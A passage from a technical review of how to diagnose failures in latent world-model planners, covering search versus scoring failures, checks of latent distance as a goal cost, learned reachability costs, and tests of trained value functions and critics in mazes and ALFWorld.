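Search failures turned into scoring failures as the predictor got worse. This happened at 6 bits for DINO-WM and 4 bits for JEPA-WM, so the same task can produce either kind of failure depending on the model. Some counts are small, but the trend is clear for both models.

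The distance to the goal can have a similar effect. When Jia and colleagues doubled it on PushT, 13 of DINO-WM's 25 failures were scoring failures, while 18 of JEPA-WM's 19 were still search failures.

### Whether the label helps to choose a remedy

If the search is at fault, better candidates should help. Jia and colleagues retrieved 100 demonstration segments with start and end positions similar to the current task's, and added them to CEM's final candidates without changing the cost function. On the 96 PushT episodes, DINO-WM then solved 78 instead of 62, and JEPA-WM solved 82 instead of 68. All 30 repaired failures were search failures, and none of the ten scoring failures improved. On the 112 Meta-World tasks, the planner picked a retrieved segment once with DINO-WM and never with JEPA-WM.

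They then compared two other ways of using demonstrations. A *warm start* puts the demonstrations into CEM's first round, and the search then refines them. *Averaging* executes the mean of the 30 closest demonstrations and uses no world model. The table gives the number of episodes solved, where the warm start uses DINO-WM as its world model.

| Task | Usual kind of failure | Warm start | Averaging |
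|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (96) | search | 80 | 44 |
| Wall (64) | search | 59 | 3 |
| Meta-World (168) | scoring | 100 | 127 |
| RoboCasa (90) | scoring | 77 | 88 |

Averaging did badly on Wall because the demonstrations pass through the door at different times, so their mean misses it. On Meta-World, averaging avoided the model's errors. But most of its advantage over the warm start came from putting the hand in the right place, and the retrieval had used the hand's goal position. Without that information, averaging solved 13 of the 168 tasks instead of 127.

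The better remedy also changed within PushT as the predictor lost precision. Jia and colleagues fixed a rule in advance that compares how often CEM fails by scoring with how often averaging fails. They tested it on 96 new episodes for each combination of two models and five precisions. Following the rule solved 678 of the 960 episodes, compared with 530 for always averaging and 517 for always using the warm start.

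That gain doesn't depend on the diagnosis, however. Comparing the success rates of CEM and averaging on development tasks led to the same choice in all ten cases. Choosing a remedy separately for each failure, with the warm start for search failures and the average for scoring failures, repaired 277 of 446, compared with 287 for the rule, which uses one remedy throughout each case. An engineer who can try both remedies can therefore skip the test. The test is still useful for explaining why one works, and for ruling out demanding fixes, such as a much larger search, before anyone builds them.

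### Replacing the predictor with the true dynamics

Another way to test whether the predictor is at fault is to replace it with a perfect one. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues did this with LeWorldModel by running every candidate in the real simulator. They kept the encoder, the latent distance, the search settings and the episodes the same. Each task had 12 sets of 50 episodes.

| Task | Learned predictor | True dynamics | Failures with true dynamics | No goal-reaching candidate at either replan |
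|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 139 | 127 |
| TwoRoom | 87.7% | 85.5% | 87 | 86 |

On Cube, perfect predictions removed about a third of the failures. On TwoRoom they didn't help, and the two-point drop could be due to chance. The planner made two plans per episode, and Gao and colleagues logged whether any of the 300 candidates recorded for each plan reached the goal. In nearly all the remaining failures, no recorded candidate reached the goal.

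They conclude that the search is at fault and the ranking is sound. The swap does rule out prediction error as the cause of those failures, but the evidence for a sound ranking is weaker than it looks. When a population contained any successful candidates, the top-ranked candidate succeeded 95.6% of the time on Cube and 99.6% on TwoRoom. Around 93–95% of all candidates in those populations succeeded, so a random choice would have done nearly as well on Cube.

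If no candidate in the population succeeds, the cause is still unclear, because the planning cost had already influenced which candidates CEM sampled. CEM may have started too far from any solution, or the latent distance may have steered it in the wrong direction. Singh traced the failures on distant TwoRoom goals to the planning cost, which makes the second explanation plausible for at least some tasks.

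When the dynamics are exact, scoring a known solution would not show whether to change the search or the cost. A solution that ends in the goal picture would have a cost of zero, so almost any failure would count as a search failure. That label would be correct, but the best fix might still be a cost that falls more steadily on the way to the goal.

In Gao and colleagues' tests with the learned predictor, doubling CEM rounds from 30 to 60 raised success only from 66% to 68% on one set of Cube episodes and left it at 90% on one set from TwoRoom. Extra rounds mostly refine the region CEM has already converged on, so they are a weak test of whether searching elsewhere would have worked better.

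Starting the search from a retrieved demonstration had a much larger effect. With the same learned predictor and cost function, success rose from 66.2% to 88.3% on Cube and from 87.7% to 98.2% on TwoRoom. This is consistent with a search problem, but a warm start can also fix scoring failures by keeping the search near demonstrations, where the model is more accurate. In Jia and colleagues' Meta-World tasks, where every failure was a scoring failure, a warm start raised DINO-WM's successes from 45 to 88 of 112.

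A swap like this requires restoring the simulator exactly before each candidate. Gao and colleagues had to leave out PushT because their simulator did not restore contacts between objects correctly, and a workaround cut the ordinary planner's success from 94% to 30%. Running the unchanged planner in the modified simulator first would reveal such a problem. Seeing how prediction errors and a poor cost function act together requires swapping both parts, not just one.

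### How far to trust a label

A label depends on which known solution the engineer uses. Another solution to the same task might have a lower predicted cost, which could change the label from scoring failure to search failure. Jia and colleagues checked this by substituting other successful plans. For each of the 20 PushT failures, most substitutes gave the original label. On Meta-World, 49 of 50 labels stayed the same, as did 170 of 187 with the less precise PushT models.

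The diagnosis also depends on which candidates the engineer records. On the 64 PushT tasks, Jia and colleagues stored only 900 of the 9,000 candidates, and on Wall they stored only the last round. An unrecorded candidate might have had a lower cost than the known solution, in which case a failure labeled as a search failure would really be a scoring failure. On the 96 evaluation episodes they kept all the candidates, and using only the last round gave the same labels. Storing every candidate's cost takes little space, so it is usually worth doing.

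An episode with either label may have other faults too. The search may miss a good plan while the scoring is also wrong, and a cost that ranks one known solution first may rank other candidates badly. The evidence for search failures comes from two simple tasks on a flat surface, with one plan per episode and no replanning.

The largest practical obstacle is the need for a known solution to every episode under test. Yin and colleagues remove this need by counting a failure as a search error if another planner with the same model, cost function and computing budget would avoid it, and as a model error otherwise. Suppose the original planner fails in 40% of episodes and a second planner in 25%. Then search errors account for at least 15 percentage points of the original failures, and model errors for at most 25. A third planner might fail less often, which would raise the first bound and lower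 the second. The comparison is valid only if the second planner gets no outside help, so a search that starts from demonstrations doesn't qualify.

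## Checking whether distance to the goal works as a value estimate

A plan towards a distant goal ends well short of it, so the planner needs a way to pick the most promising endpoint. Planners with no trained value function use latent distance to the goal. An engineer can check how well this works without running the planner or having a known solution.

### The distance-band check

1. Collect pairs of observations, including some as far apart as the planner's starts and goals.
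2. Encode both observations and compute the planning cost between them exactly as the planner does.
3. Record how far apart the two states really are. In a simulator, this is the length of the shortest feasible path. Without access to the simulator's state, use the number of steps between two frames of the same recording.
4. Group the pairs into bands by true distance and compute the average cost in each band.

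The cost should keep rising with distance from the goal over the whole range. Where it levels off, moving toward the goal has the same cost as standing still, and where it falls, the planner can lower its cost by moving away from the goal.

A single correlation over all pairs is less useful. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost et al., 2026) reports the rank correlation between latent distance and distance in the task's own variables, such as the block's position and angle. On PushT, it was 0.13 for LeWorldModel and 0.70 for DINO-WM. Yet LeWorldModel solves about 90% of PushT goals that are 25 steps away, probably because short tasks only need latent distance to be accurate near the goal.

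### Flattening and reversal in TwoRoom

Singh ran this check on a reproduction of LeWorldModel, using 7,140 pairs of positions in TwoRoom. The agent succeeds if it comes within 16 units of the goal.

| True distance (units) | Mean latent distance | Correlation within the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 | 0.67 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 | 0.18 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 | 0.12 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 | 0.10 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 | 0.12 |
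| 100–120 | 20.7 | −0.03 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 | falling |
| 150–300 | 19.9 | falling |

Latent distance is nearly flat once the goal is about 80 units away. Beyond about 120 units it falls, but by less than 4%, so the flattening is probably the larger problem. The planner's results fit this pattern. It reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units away, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of its 37 failures on distant goals, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

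The predictor was not the bottleneck in planning. Singh compared it with a baseline that assumes nothing moves. The predictor's errors were 9% as large as the baseline's after 25 simulator steps, which is as far as the planner looks ahead, and 19% as large after 75.

Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, explain why latent distance tends to level off. Let $X_k$ be the latent state $k$ steps before a goal state $Y$. The average squared distance between them is

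$$\mathbb E\lVert X_k-Y\rVert^2=B(k)-2q(k),$$

where $B$ depends only on the average and spread of each state, and $q$ measures how strongly the two vary together. If both $B$ and $q$ stop changing as $k$ grows, so does the average distance.

LeWorldModel's training pushes its 192 latent coordinates towards independent Gaussians with a variance of 1. Two unrelated states drawn from that distribution lie about $\sqrt{2\times192}\approx19.6$ apart, close to the plateau in Singh's table. So two positions 80 units apart in the same room plan are already almost as far apart in latent space as two unrelated pictures. In two other checkpoints that Singh trained with the same kind of target, latent distance kept rising, so the Gaussian target doesn't make this plateau inevitable.

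Singh compared four checkpoints, including the one released by LeWorldModel's developers. The rank correlations between latent and true distance were 0.87, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.42, and the success rates on distant goals were 80%, 66%, 26% and 14%. The two measures rank the checkpoints in the same order, but this is suggestive at best, because each checkpoint comes from a single training run and two lists of four would match by chance one time in 24. The two better checkpoints also used a different format for actions and pixels. Singh says both had a shorter input history too, but Singh's earlier reproduction lists the full three frames for one of them. So the cause of the flattening in the other two is unknown.

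Singh tested only TwoRoom, but You et al. found that LeWorldModel's median latent distance also flattens after a short range on PushT, Cube and Reacher (where a two-link arm has to match a pose). They mapped latent distance to one goal in TwoRoom. It ordered positions well within 12 pixels of the goal (rank correlation 0.91), but not over the whole floor (−0.17). Some regions far from the goal had a lower latent distance than their surroundings, and an agent that entered one got stuck.

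Yu and Ye ran the step-counting version of the check in a four-room environment and in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through a maze. They took pairs of states five simulator steps apart on the same run and compared their costs to a later goal. With the goal roughly 90 to 115 steps away, latent distance was lower for the nearer state in 53% of pairs in AntMaze and 50% in the four rooms, compared with 50% for guessing in both. A cost they had trained using the order of recorded frames was lower for the nearer state in 68% of pairs in AntMaze and 62% in the four rooms. The runs came from a planner that used this trained cost, which may have given it an advantage.

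### Position information that barely affects the distance

The encoder's latent states still contained the agent's position. Singh fitted a linear probe to 350 of these states, and on 150 others it recovered the position with an $R^2$ of 0.992 and an average error of 1.7 units.

A small example shows how a latent state can contain the position while its distances ignore it. Let the latent state be $z=(0.1\,x,\;n)$, where $x$ is the position and $n$ is something irrelevant, such as lighting, that varies independently and by the same amount. A probe recovers $x$ perfectly by multiplying the first number by ten. But the squared distance between two states is

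$$\lVert z-z'\rVert^2=0.01\,(x-x')^2+(n-n')^2,$$

so position contributes about 1% of it on average. Hu and colleagues prove the general result: even when a linear probe recovers the state exactly, the correlation between latent distance and state distance can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, measured this share in three trained copies of LeWorldModel. They fitted a linear probe for the agent's two position coordinates and split the difference between each predicted end state and the goal into two parts: the part the probe reads and the remainder. The part the probe reads made up 0.5–0.7% of the squared distance. (Two directions out of 192 would make up about 1% if all counted equally.)

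They then planned by minimizing each part separately. On 40 TwoRoom episodes, planning succeeded 1.7% of the time with the full distance, 90.8% with the position part alone and 1.7% with the remainder alone. The result held when they refitted the probe without any recordings that supplied test starts or goals.

You and colleagues suggest instead that the latent states lie on a curved surface, so a straight line between two distant states leaves the surface. They link each stored training state to its near neighbours and measure distance to the goal along the shortest path through these links. This uses latent distance only at short range, where it is reliable. On the most distant goals they tested, it raised success from 27% to 95% in TwoRoom and by about 15 percentage points on both Cube and PushT, with no further training.

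### Changing only the cost

Singh's main experiment replaced the planning cost and kept the encoder, predictor and search unchanged. The first new cost was the distance between the positions that the probe decoded from the predicted end state and from the goal. The second came from a small network trained, without position data, to predict how many steps separated two frames from the same recording.

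The table's results come from the same checkpoint as the distance bands, and each success rate is measured over 50 episodes. The "wall ratio" is the average cost between positions in different rooms divided by the average cost between positions in the same room, for pairs the same straight-line distance apart.

| Planning cost | Correlation with straight-line distance | Wall ratio | Success, 25 steps | Success, 100 steps |
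|---|---|---|---|---|
| latent distance | 0.43 | 0.96 | 94% | 26% |
| decoded position | 0.99 | 1.00 | 92% | 88% |
| learned step count | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% | 98% |

On the distant goals, the agent did clearly better when it planned with decoded position or the learned step count than with latent distance. With decoded position, it solved 31 episodes that it had failed with latent distance and failed none that it had solved. With the learned step count, it solved 37 that it had failed and failed one that it had solved. The recorded routes to these goals had wandered, so shorter ones were possible, and with the learned step count the agent typically arrived within 24 to 49 steps.

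The learned step count is the worse measure of straight-line distance, partly because it accounts for the wall. For positions 40 to 60 units apart, it predicted 35 steps within a room and 45 steps between rooms, where the agent has to go through the door. Decoded position gives the same estimate in both cases. Latent distance was slightly lower between rooms, when it should have been higher.

Singh concludes that a planning cost should measure reachability, the number of steps needed to get somewhere, rather than proximity. The reasoning is sound, but the success rates are weaker support for it. The two new costs solved 44 and 49 of the same 50 episodes, and a two-sided paired test on that difference can't give a p-value below 0.0625. Also, a planner that ignores the wall still does well in this room.

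Yu and Ye tried a similar replacement on four tasks. Success rose on all four, from an average of 33% to 63%, though on Cube they also shortened the rollout. Averaging the cost over every predicted state, instead of using only the last one, cut success on Cube from 63% to 4%. They suggest that averaging penalises the early movements that prepare a grasp, which do not yet bring the cube closer to its goal.

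### Costs trained on real states and used on imagined ones

Singh repeated the experiment on the weights that LeWorldModel's developers released. The planner reached 14% of the distant goals when it used latent distance as its value estimate, 34% with the learned step count, and 70% with decoded position.

Singh's explanation is that the step-count network learned from encodings of real frames, while the planner applies it to predicted latent states. If the predictor is inaccurate, those states can be unlike anything in the network's training data. On Singh's own checkpoint, the network's average error was 12.5 steps for real states and 12.9 for predicted ones. On the released weights, the error rose from 10.4 steps for real states to 18.0 for predicted ones. A linear probe's error tends to grow more gradually as inputs become less familiar.

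This can't be the whole explanation, because the 34% was measured after Singh retrained the network on both real and predicted states, which reduced the errors to 7.4 and 8.2 steps. The retraining used predictions for recorded actions, but CEM searches well beyond those actions and tends to select candidates whose cost is underestimated. Comparing the learned cost of each candidate's predicted and real outcomes would test for this.

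A learned cost can work without being trained on predicted states. Li, Wang and colleagues trained their step-count cost only on real frames, and it raised success on distant TwoRoom goals from 7.0% to 96.7% across three copies of LeWorldModel. In a separate test with nearer goals on seven other checkpoints, success rose on four, stayed the same on two and fell on one, from 45 to 30 of 50 episodes. A learned cost therefore needs testing on each checkpoint that will use it.

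### Training the model to judge reachability

RC-aux, the training method that Li, Li and colleagues applied to LeWorldModel, builds reachability into the model itself. A small network $R(z,z',h)$ estimates the probability that the agent can get from $z$ to $z'$ within $h$ steps. Its training labels come from recordings. If $z'$ appears $\Delta$ steps after $z$, the label is

$$y=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } h\ge\Delta,\\ 0 & \text{if } h<\Delta.\end{cases}$$

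A pair of frames 12 steps apart is thus labelled reachable within 15 steps but not within 10. The network can't get both labels right only by recognising that the frames come from the same recording. It also trains on predicted states, because the planner will use it to evaluate them. The labels are imperfect, since a recording that follows an indirect route makes a place seem harder to reach than it is.

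RC-aux also trains the predictor on several steps at a time. During planning, it lowers the cost of a candidate if the goal looks reachable from some point along the predicted path. Li, Li and colleagues tested these parts separately. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Added to training | Planning cost | TwoRoom | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | latent distance | 84.8 | 52.8 |
| multi-step prediction | latent distance | 86.4 | 69.6 |
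| reachability | latent distance | 92.4 | 60.0 |
| both | latent distance | 93.2 | 74.8 |
| both | latent distance and reachability | 98.0 | 83.6 |

In TwoRoom, most of the gain came from reachability. On Wall, multi-step prediction alone added 17 points and reachability training alone added 7, so much of the method's best-known result probably comes from better prediction. RC-aux made no difference on PushT, where the original model already succeeded in 91% of episodes.

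### Comparing two costs on the same candidates

The distance-band check uses pairs of real states, but a planner compares predicted ones, so Li, Wang and colleagues also tested latent distance and their learned step count on predicted states. For each of 100 TwoRoom episodes with distant goals, they drew 300 random action sequences and predicted where each would end. They ranked the sequences by each measure and compared each ranking with the true one, which is based on the length of the shortest path left to the goal after executing the actions.

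| Cost | Rank correlation with the true order | Position of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| latent distance | 0.02 | top 32% |
| learned step count | 0.73 | top 4% |
| decoded position | 0.86 | top 1% |
| step count trained on shuffled labels | 0.12 | top 34% |

Latent distance was almost unrelated to the true order. The shuffled-label control used the same network and training pairs, but planning with it never succeeded. The gain therefore came from the step counts, not the added network. These rankings are for one copy of the model. Across three copies, with the test recordings excluded from training, the correlation rose from 0.01 to 0.58.

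A bad cost can also steer the search away from good plans, which may have caused the TwoRoom failures in *IMWM*. Li, Wang and colleagues ran CEM with latent distance, but at each replan they used the simulator to pick the best candidate from the last round. Even then, only 20.7% of episodes succeeded, compared with 99.3% when the learned cost guided the search and the simulator picked the candidate in the same way.

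How well a model ranks random candidates doesn't fully predict how often it succeeds. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo et al., 2026) compares versions of LeWorldModel on PushT whose probe scores were nearly identical. The original's scores for random candidates had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the true order, and it succeeded in 49% of episodes. Training it to infer the action between two states raised these figures to 0.42 and 64%. A version that also learned to predict actions from the current state and the goal had almost the same correlation, 0.41, but succeeded in 93% of episodes.

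Li, Wang and colleagues also saw limited gains on PushT, where they trained a cost on the true positions of the block and pusher and added it to latent distance. For goals 50 steps away, the rank correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.82, but success rose only from 40% to 53%. Pushing a block also depends on predicting contact accurately and finding the right push.

### Why single-number costs failed on Far Door

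Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, reached a less hopeful conclusion about repairing the cost. They tested planners based on LeWorldModel on Far Door, a version of TwoRoom designed to be deceptive. Among planners whose cost gave each candidate a single number, including those with a learned value estimate, the best succeeded in 26.5% of held-out cases. Planners that used a local controller to reach intermediate goals succeeded in 78.8% to 92.7%.

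A single number is enough to guide a planner if it is the exact number of steps left to the goal. From any state, at least one action reduces that number by one, so a planner that always takes such an action reaches the goal. The Far Door result therefore doesn't prove that a single number is too little information. The costs tested there must have been far from the exact step count, or the predictor or search must have prevented the planner from using them.

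This result may differ from Singh's partly because of the size of the detour. In Singh's tests, the wall added about a quarter to the predicted step count, and a cost function that ignored the wall still reached 88%. On a deceptive task, heading straight for the goal leads to a dead end.

A learned cost can still work when reaching the goal requires a long detour. Li, Wang and colleagues tested their step-count cost in a grid maze with two walls whose openings are at opposite ends, where it raised success from 15% to 88%. The recorded paths covered the same maze.

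The training data may matter more. Li, Wang and colleagues found that planning in TwoRoom always succeeded with a cost function trained on true path lengths, but never when the training data left out all states near the door. Limiting step-count training to frames at most 50 steps apart cut success from 97.5% to 36.7%. When a cost function trained on one layout was used on others, success was only 70% and 44% with the door in two new places, and zero with the wall rotated. If the Far Door cases need routes that are rare in the recordings, a learned cost function could fail for the same reasons.

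Intermediate goals avoid much of this difficulty because the planner only compares nearby states, where latent distance works. But the route may come largely from the recordings. Vesessook and Yang found that simply retrieving the nearest stored example also worked well, so the advantage of intermediate goals over single-number costs may come as much from stored routes as from better planning.

They also found a simpler fault that can look like a bad latent distance. The planner scores the state at the end of its plan but replans before reaching it, a problem Bansal and colleagues described. Scoring the predicted state at the point where execution stops fixed the problem in PushT and ordinary TwoRoom. Singh's planner executes its whole plan before replanning, so this fault can't explain the flattening there.

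On a task like Far Door, an engineer can check a cost by computing it along a known route through the door. If the cost rises on the way to the door, minimizing it favors turning back. If it falls steadily all the way to the goal and the planner still fails, the engineer can check the predicted states and the search next.

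## Checking a trained value function against real outcomes

Some planners, such as TD-MPC2, train a value function instead of using latent distance as a substitute. Reinforcement learning for language models often trains one alongside the policy, called a critic. A value function predicts the outcome from a given state, so an engineer can check it by continuing from that state and recording what happens.

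### What the number should be

A policy $\pi$ is whatever chooses the actions, including a planner's search. The value of a state under that policy is the expected discounted reward from there on:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k+1}\,\Big|\,s_t=s\Big].$$

If the only reward is 1 for success at the end and there is no discounting, the value of a state $s$ is the probability of success from $s$. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the value function.

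The check has four steps.

1. Choose states from the planner's own runs, including failed ones.
2. Restore each state in the simulator and clear any stored plan.
3. Run the policy to the end $K$ times with different random seeds.
4. Average the returns and compare the average with the predicted value.

The average outcome of $K$ continuations from a state is a Monte Carlo estimate of the state's value. If each outcome is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, the standard error is $\sqrt{v(1-v)/K}$, where $v$ is the true value. At $v=0.5$, this is 29 percentage points with three continuations, 12.5 with 16 and 3 with 256. Separating a state worth 0.5 from one worth 0.6 by two standard errors of the difference takes about 200 continuations from each.

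In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) choose the number of continuations for each state based on how precise the estimate is. They start with 128 and add 64 at a time until the 95% interval extends no more than 4 percentage points either side, or until they reach 256. A value near one half would need about 600 continuations to meet that target, so with at most 256, their estimates for such states have a margin of about 6 points.

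The continuations have to come from the policy that the value function describes. Some value functions estimate the return of the best possible behaviour, so continuations from an imperfect planner would make them look too optimistic. The right reference for these functions is the shortest path or a near-optimal controller.

Nobody can return a real robot to exactly the same state, so each recorded state has only one outcome. An engineer can group states by predicted value and compare each group's average predicted value with its success rate. All states from one episode share an outcome, so the sample size is the number of episodes.

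### Four properties to measure separately

A value function can be accurate in one respect and useless in another.

- *Calibration* means that predictions match success rates. Of the states valued at about 0.7, about 70% should lead to success.
- *Ranking across states* means that states leading to success have higher values than states leading to failure. AUROC measures this.
- *Rising order* means that values increase along a path that reaches the goal. Order consistency is the share of state pairs on such a path in which the later state has the higher value.
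- *Action ranking* means that, among the states that different actions lead to from one starting point, the best has the highest value.

Suppose a robot has an easy task and a hard one. In each task, it takes a good action half the time and a bad action the other half, then carries on. The table gives the true chance of success and the output of three value functions.

| State | True value | Flat | Halved | Misleading |
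|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy task, start | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| easy task, after the good action | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| easy task, after the bad action | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| hard task, start | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| hard task, after the good action | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| hard task, after the bad action | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The flat function is perfectly calibrated, because the states it values at 0.8 succeed 80% of the time on average. It also values every state of the easy task above every state of the hard one. But it gives both actions the same value, so a planner can't use it to choose between them. The halved function is badly calibrated but gets every ranking right. The misleading function values the easy task above the hard one and rises along the successful path, but it gives the bad action the higher value both times.

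A planner that compares candidate actions from its current state needs the value function to rank them correctly. Calibration matters when the planner combines the value with another quantity. For example, TD-MPC2 adds the value to predicted rewards, so if its value function produced values half as large as they should be, distant consequences would get half their proper weight.

### Why distant states are hard to order

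Errors in a trained value function tend to grow with distance from the goal. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model of this growth from the work on Hierarchical Implicit Q-Learning (HIQL). HIQL learns from recordings and has two policies, which both learn from the same value function. The upper policy proposes a state some steps ahead, and the lower one chooses actions to reach it.

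In the model, an agent moves left or right along a line. The true value of a state $d$ steps from the goal is $-d$, and the learned value is

$$\hat V=-d\,(1+\sigma z),$$

where $z$ is a standard normal error, independent for each state. If one state is $d_1$ steps away and a nearer one is $d_2$ steps away, the nearer one gets the higher value with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d_1-d_2}{\sigma\sqrt{d_1^2+d_2^2}}\right),$$

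where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With 10% noise ($\sigma=0.1$), states 50 and 49 steps from the goal are ordered correctly 56% of the time. States 50 and 40 steps away are ordered correctly 94% of the time, because the noise is about the same but the true difference is ten times as large. Only the ratio of the distances matters, so states five and four steps away are also ordered correctly 94% of the time. For a 25-step advance towards a goal 500 steps away, the order is correct only 64% of the time.

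In the model, comparing states that are further apart reduces errors. When the goal is 49 steps away, an agent that compares the states one step to its left and right chooses wrongly 39% of the time. If it first compares the states seven steps to either side, it can then compare the states one step away to choose a step towards the better one. Each comparison goes wrong 2.3% of the time, so the agent steps the wrong way less than 5% of the time.

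Assuming independent errors is pessimistic for neighbouring states, because a smooth network makes similar errors on similar inputs. If the errors at 50 and 49 steps had a correlation of 0.99, the network would order the two states correctly 92% of the time instead of 56%. An engineer therefore has to measure how often neighbouring states are out of order.

Discounting makes distant states harder still to tell apart. If the agent loses one point per step until it arrives, the true value at distance $d$ is

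$$V^*=-\frac{1-\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, covering the last 25 steps to the goal raises the value by 22.2. Going from 500 to 475 steps away raises it by only 0.19, on a scale that runs to 100, so a small error can rank the farther state higher. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 increases the 0.19 gain to 15.4, but training then has to carry information from the goal back over many more steps.

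### Order along a successful path

In *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ahn, Choi and colleagues measured the order of HIQL's values in large mazes. HIQL succeeded less than 20% of the time on many of their eight tasks. When they replaced its upper policy with one that always picked the next maze cell on the shortest route, success rose to around 90%. This showed that the lower policy was good enough, so they suspected the values used to train the upper one.

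The upper policy learns from the difference in value, $V(s_{t+k},g)-V(s_t,g)$, between two recorded states $k$ steps apart. If this difference has the wrong sign, training gives a move towards the goal less weight than it should. To measure how often this happens, Ahn and colleagues collected near-optimal paths and calculated the share of points at which the value was higher $k$ steps later. They set $k$ to 25 in AntMaze and 100 in HumanoidMaze, where a simulated humanoid walks through the maze.

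The paper's method, OTA, treats $n$ recorded steps as one when it trains the upper policy's values. With $n=15$, a goal 1,500 steps away is only 100 updates away. The table compares the two methods, with order consistency averaged over five paths. The "stitch" recordings contain only short trips, which each method has to combine into longer routes.

| Maze and recordings | HIQL order consistency | HIQL success | OTA order consistency | OTA success |
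|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze large, explore | 0.75 | 4% | 0.97 | 75% |
| AntMaze giant, stitch | 0.91 | 2% | 0.94 | 37% |
| HumanoidMaze large, stitch | 0.76 | 12% | 0.89 | 57% |
| HumanoidMaze giant, stitch | 0.71 | 28% | 0.94 | 79% |

HIQL's success rates in the two HumanoidMaze rows were probably copied incorrectly. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) lists 28% for the large maze and 3% for the giant maze on these recordings. Its 12% figure for HIQL is for a different set of giant-maze recordings.

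OTA has better order consistency and a higher success rate in every row. Slower discounting alone does not explain the difference. When Ahn and colleagues trained HIQL with a discount factor closer to 1, so that its values decayed with distance as slowly as OTA's, its order consistency stayed between 0.72 and 0.79 and its success rate between 0% and 22%.

However, order consistency predicts success poorly. In the giant AntMaze, HIQL's value rose as it should in 91% of comparisons, yet the robot almost never reached the goal. OTA's order consistency was only three percentage points higher, but its success rate was 35 points higher. This is partly because the measure covers only states on a good path, while the upper policy can also propose states off that path.

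Kang and colleagues mapped the values that several methods assigned across a maze. Ordinary networks gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. Such places can mislead a policy even when values rise steadily along the correct corridor, because a spot behind the wall may have a higher value still. To find out whether the network or the training objective caused the error, they swapped the networks of two methods. The ordinary network produced the error with either objective, while a network built to represent distances largely avoided it.

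They also use a stricter measure of coverage that compares every pair of states on a path $s_0,\dots,s_T$, instead of only those $k$ steps apart:

$$\mathcal K=\frac{2}{T(T+1)}\sum_{0\le i<j\le T}\mathbf 1\big[V(s_j,g)>V(s_i,g)\big].$$

A random order scores 0.5. With ordinary networks, the score fell as the discount factor approached 1, in some cases almost to 0.5. But in long mazes, information about the goal reaches the start only if the discount factor is above 0.995. Kang and colleagues kept the score high by defining the value as minus the distance between a learned vector for the state and one for the goal. Scores from the two measures aren't comparable, because most pairs on a long path are far apart, which makes them easier to order.

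### Choosing between actions

An engineer can test action ranking directly by using the value function to choose actions. Gao and colleagues did this in ALFWorld with a language model they had trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses a critic. At every step, the model proposed four actions. The team executed each distinct action in a copy of the game and used the critic to estimate the value of the resulting state. The agent then took the action that led to the highest-valued state. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing actions, over 274 games.

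| How the agent chooses | Success |
|---|---|
| first proposal | 54.4% |
| most common proposal | 56.9% |
| a proposal that finishes the task, otherwise the most common | 59.5% |
| critic's value of the next state, predicted by an untrained model | 61.7% |
| critic's value of the next state, predicted by a trained model | 66.4% |
| critic's value of the real next state | 70.4% |

Choosing moves by the critic's values for the real next states scored 13.5 points higher than majority vote, with a standard error of 2.8. Recognising finishing moves accounts for less than three of these points, so the critic's values must also have been accurate for many intermediate steps.

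Some of the gain comes from information the agent would not normally have. For example, opening three cupboards in copies of the game reveals which one holds the plate. When the team hid newly revealed objects from the critic, success fell to 59.1%. The 66.4% is therefore a fairer estimate of how much the critic can help a planner, because a predicted next state contains no new observations of the game.

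In another test, the critic seemed much worse. The team picked states at random, executed each distinct proposed action and estimated its chance of success from three continuations. The estimates differed in 195 pairs of actions, and the critic ordered only 57% of these pairs correctly.

Success rates estimated from three continuations are noisy, which explains part of this result. If two actions have true success rates of 60% and 50% and their estimates differ, the better action has the higher estimate only 63% of the time, so even a perfect critic would score 63% on such pairs. The accuracy figure also counts all pairs equally, although many of the choices hardly matter. The median gap between the critic's two values was only 0.008. The critic's accuracy was 53% on the half of pairs with smaller gaps and 71% on the quarter with the largest. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded in all three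 continuations and the other in none, and the critic ordered 11 of them correctly. An agent can gain a lot from a critic that gets the few decisive choices right, especially over games of up to 40 steps.

So an engineer should report accuracy by the size of the gap, or measure directly how much the critic's preferences are worth. Gao and colleagues do the latter during training. They return to a random step of a finished episode, take a different action and play on to the end. If $G$ and $G'$ are the outcomes of the two actions and $\hat V$ and $\hat V'$ the critic's values for their predicted next states, the average gain over $n$ pairs is

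$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(G_i-G'_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat V_i-\hat V'_i).$$

A gain of 0.05 means the critic's preferred action succeeds 5 percentage points more often than the other. One continuation per action is enough, because the noise averages out over many pairs. The team calculates the gain separately for small, medium and large gaps, and ignores the critic wherever the gain is not positive.

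### Critics that recognise the task but not the step

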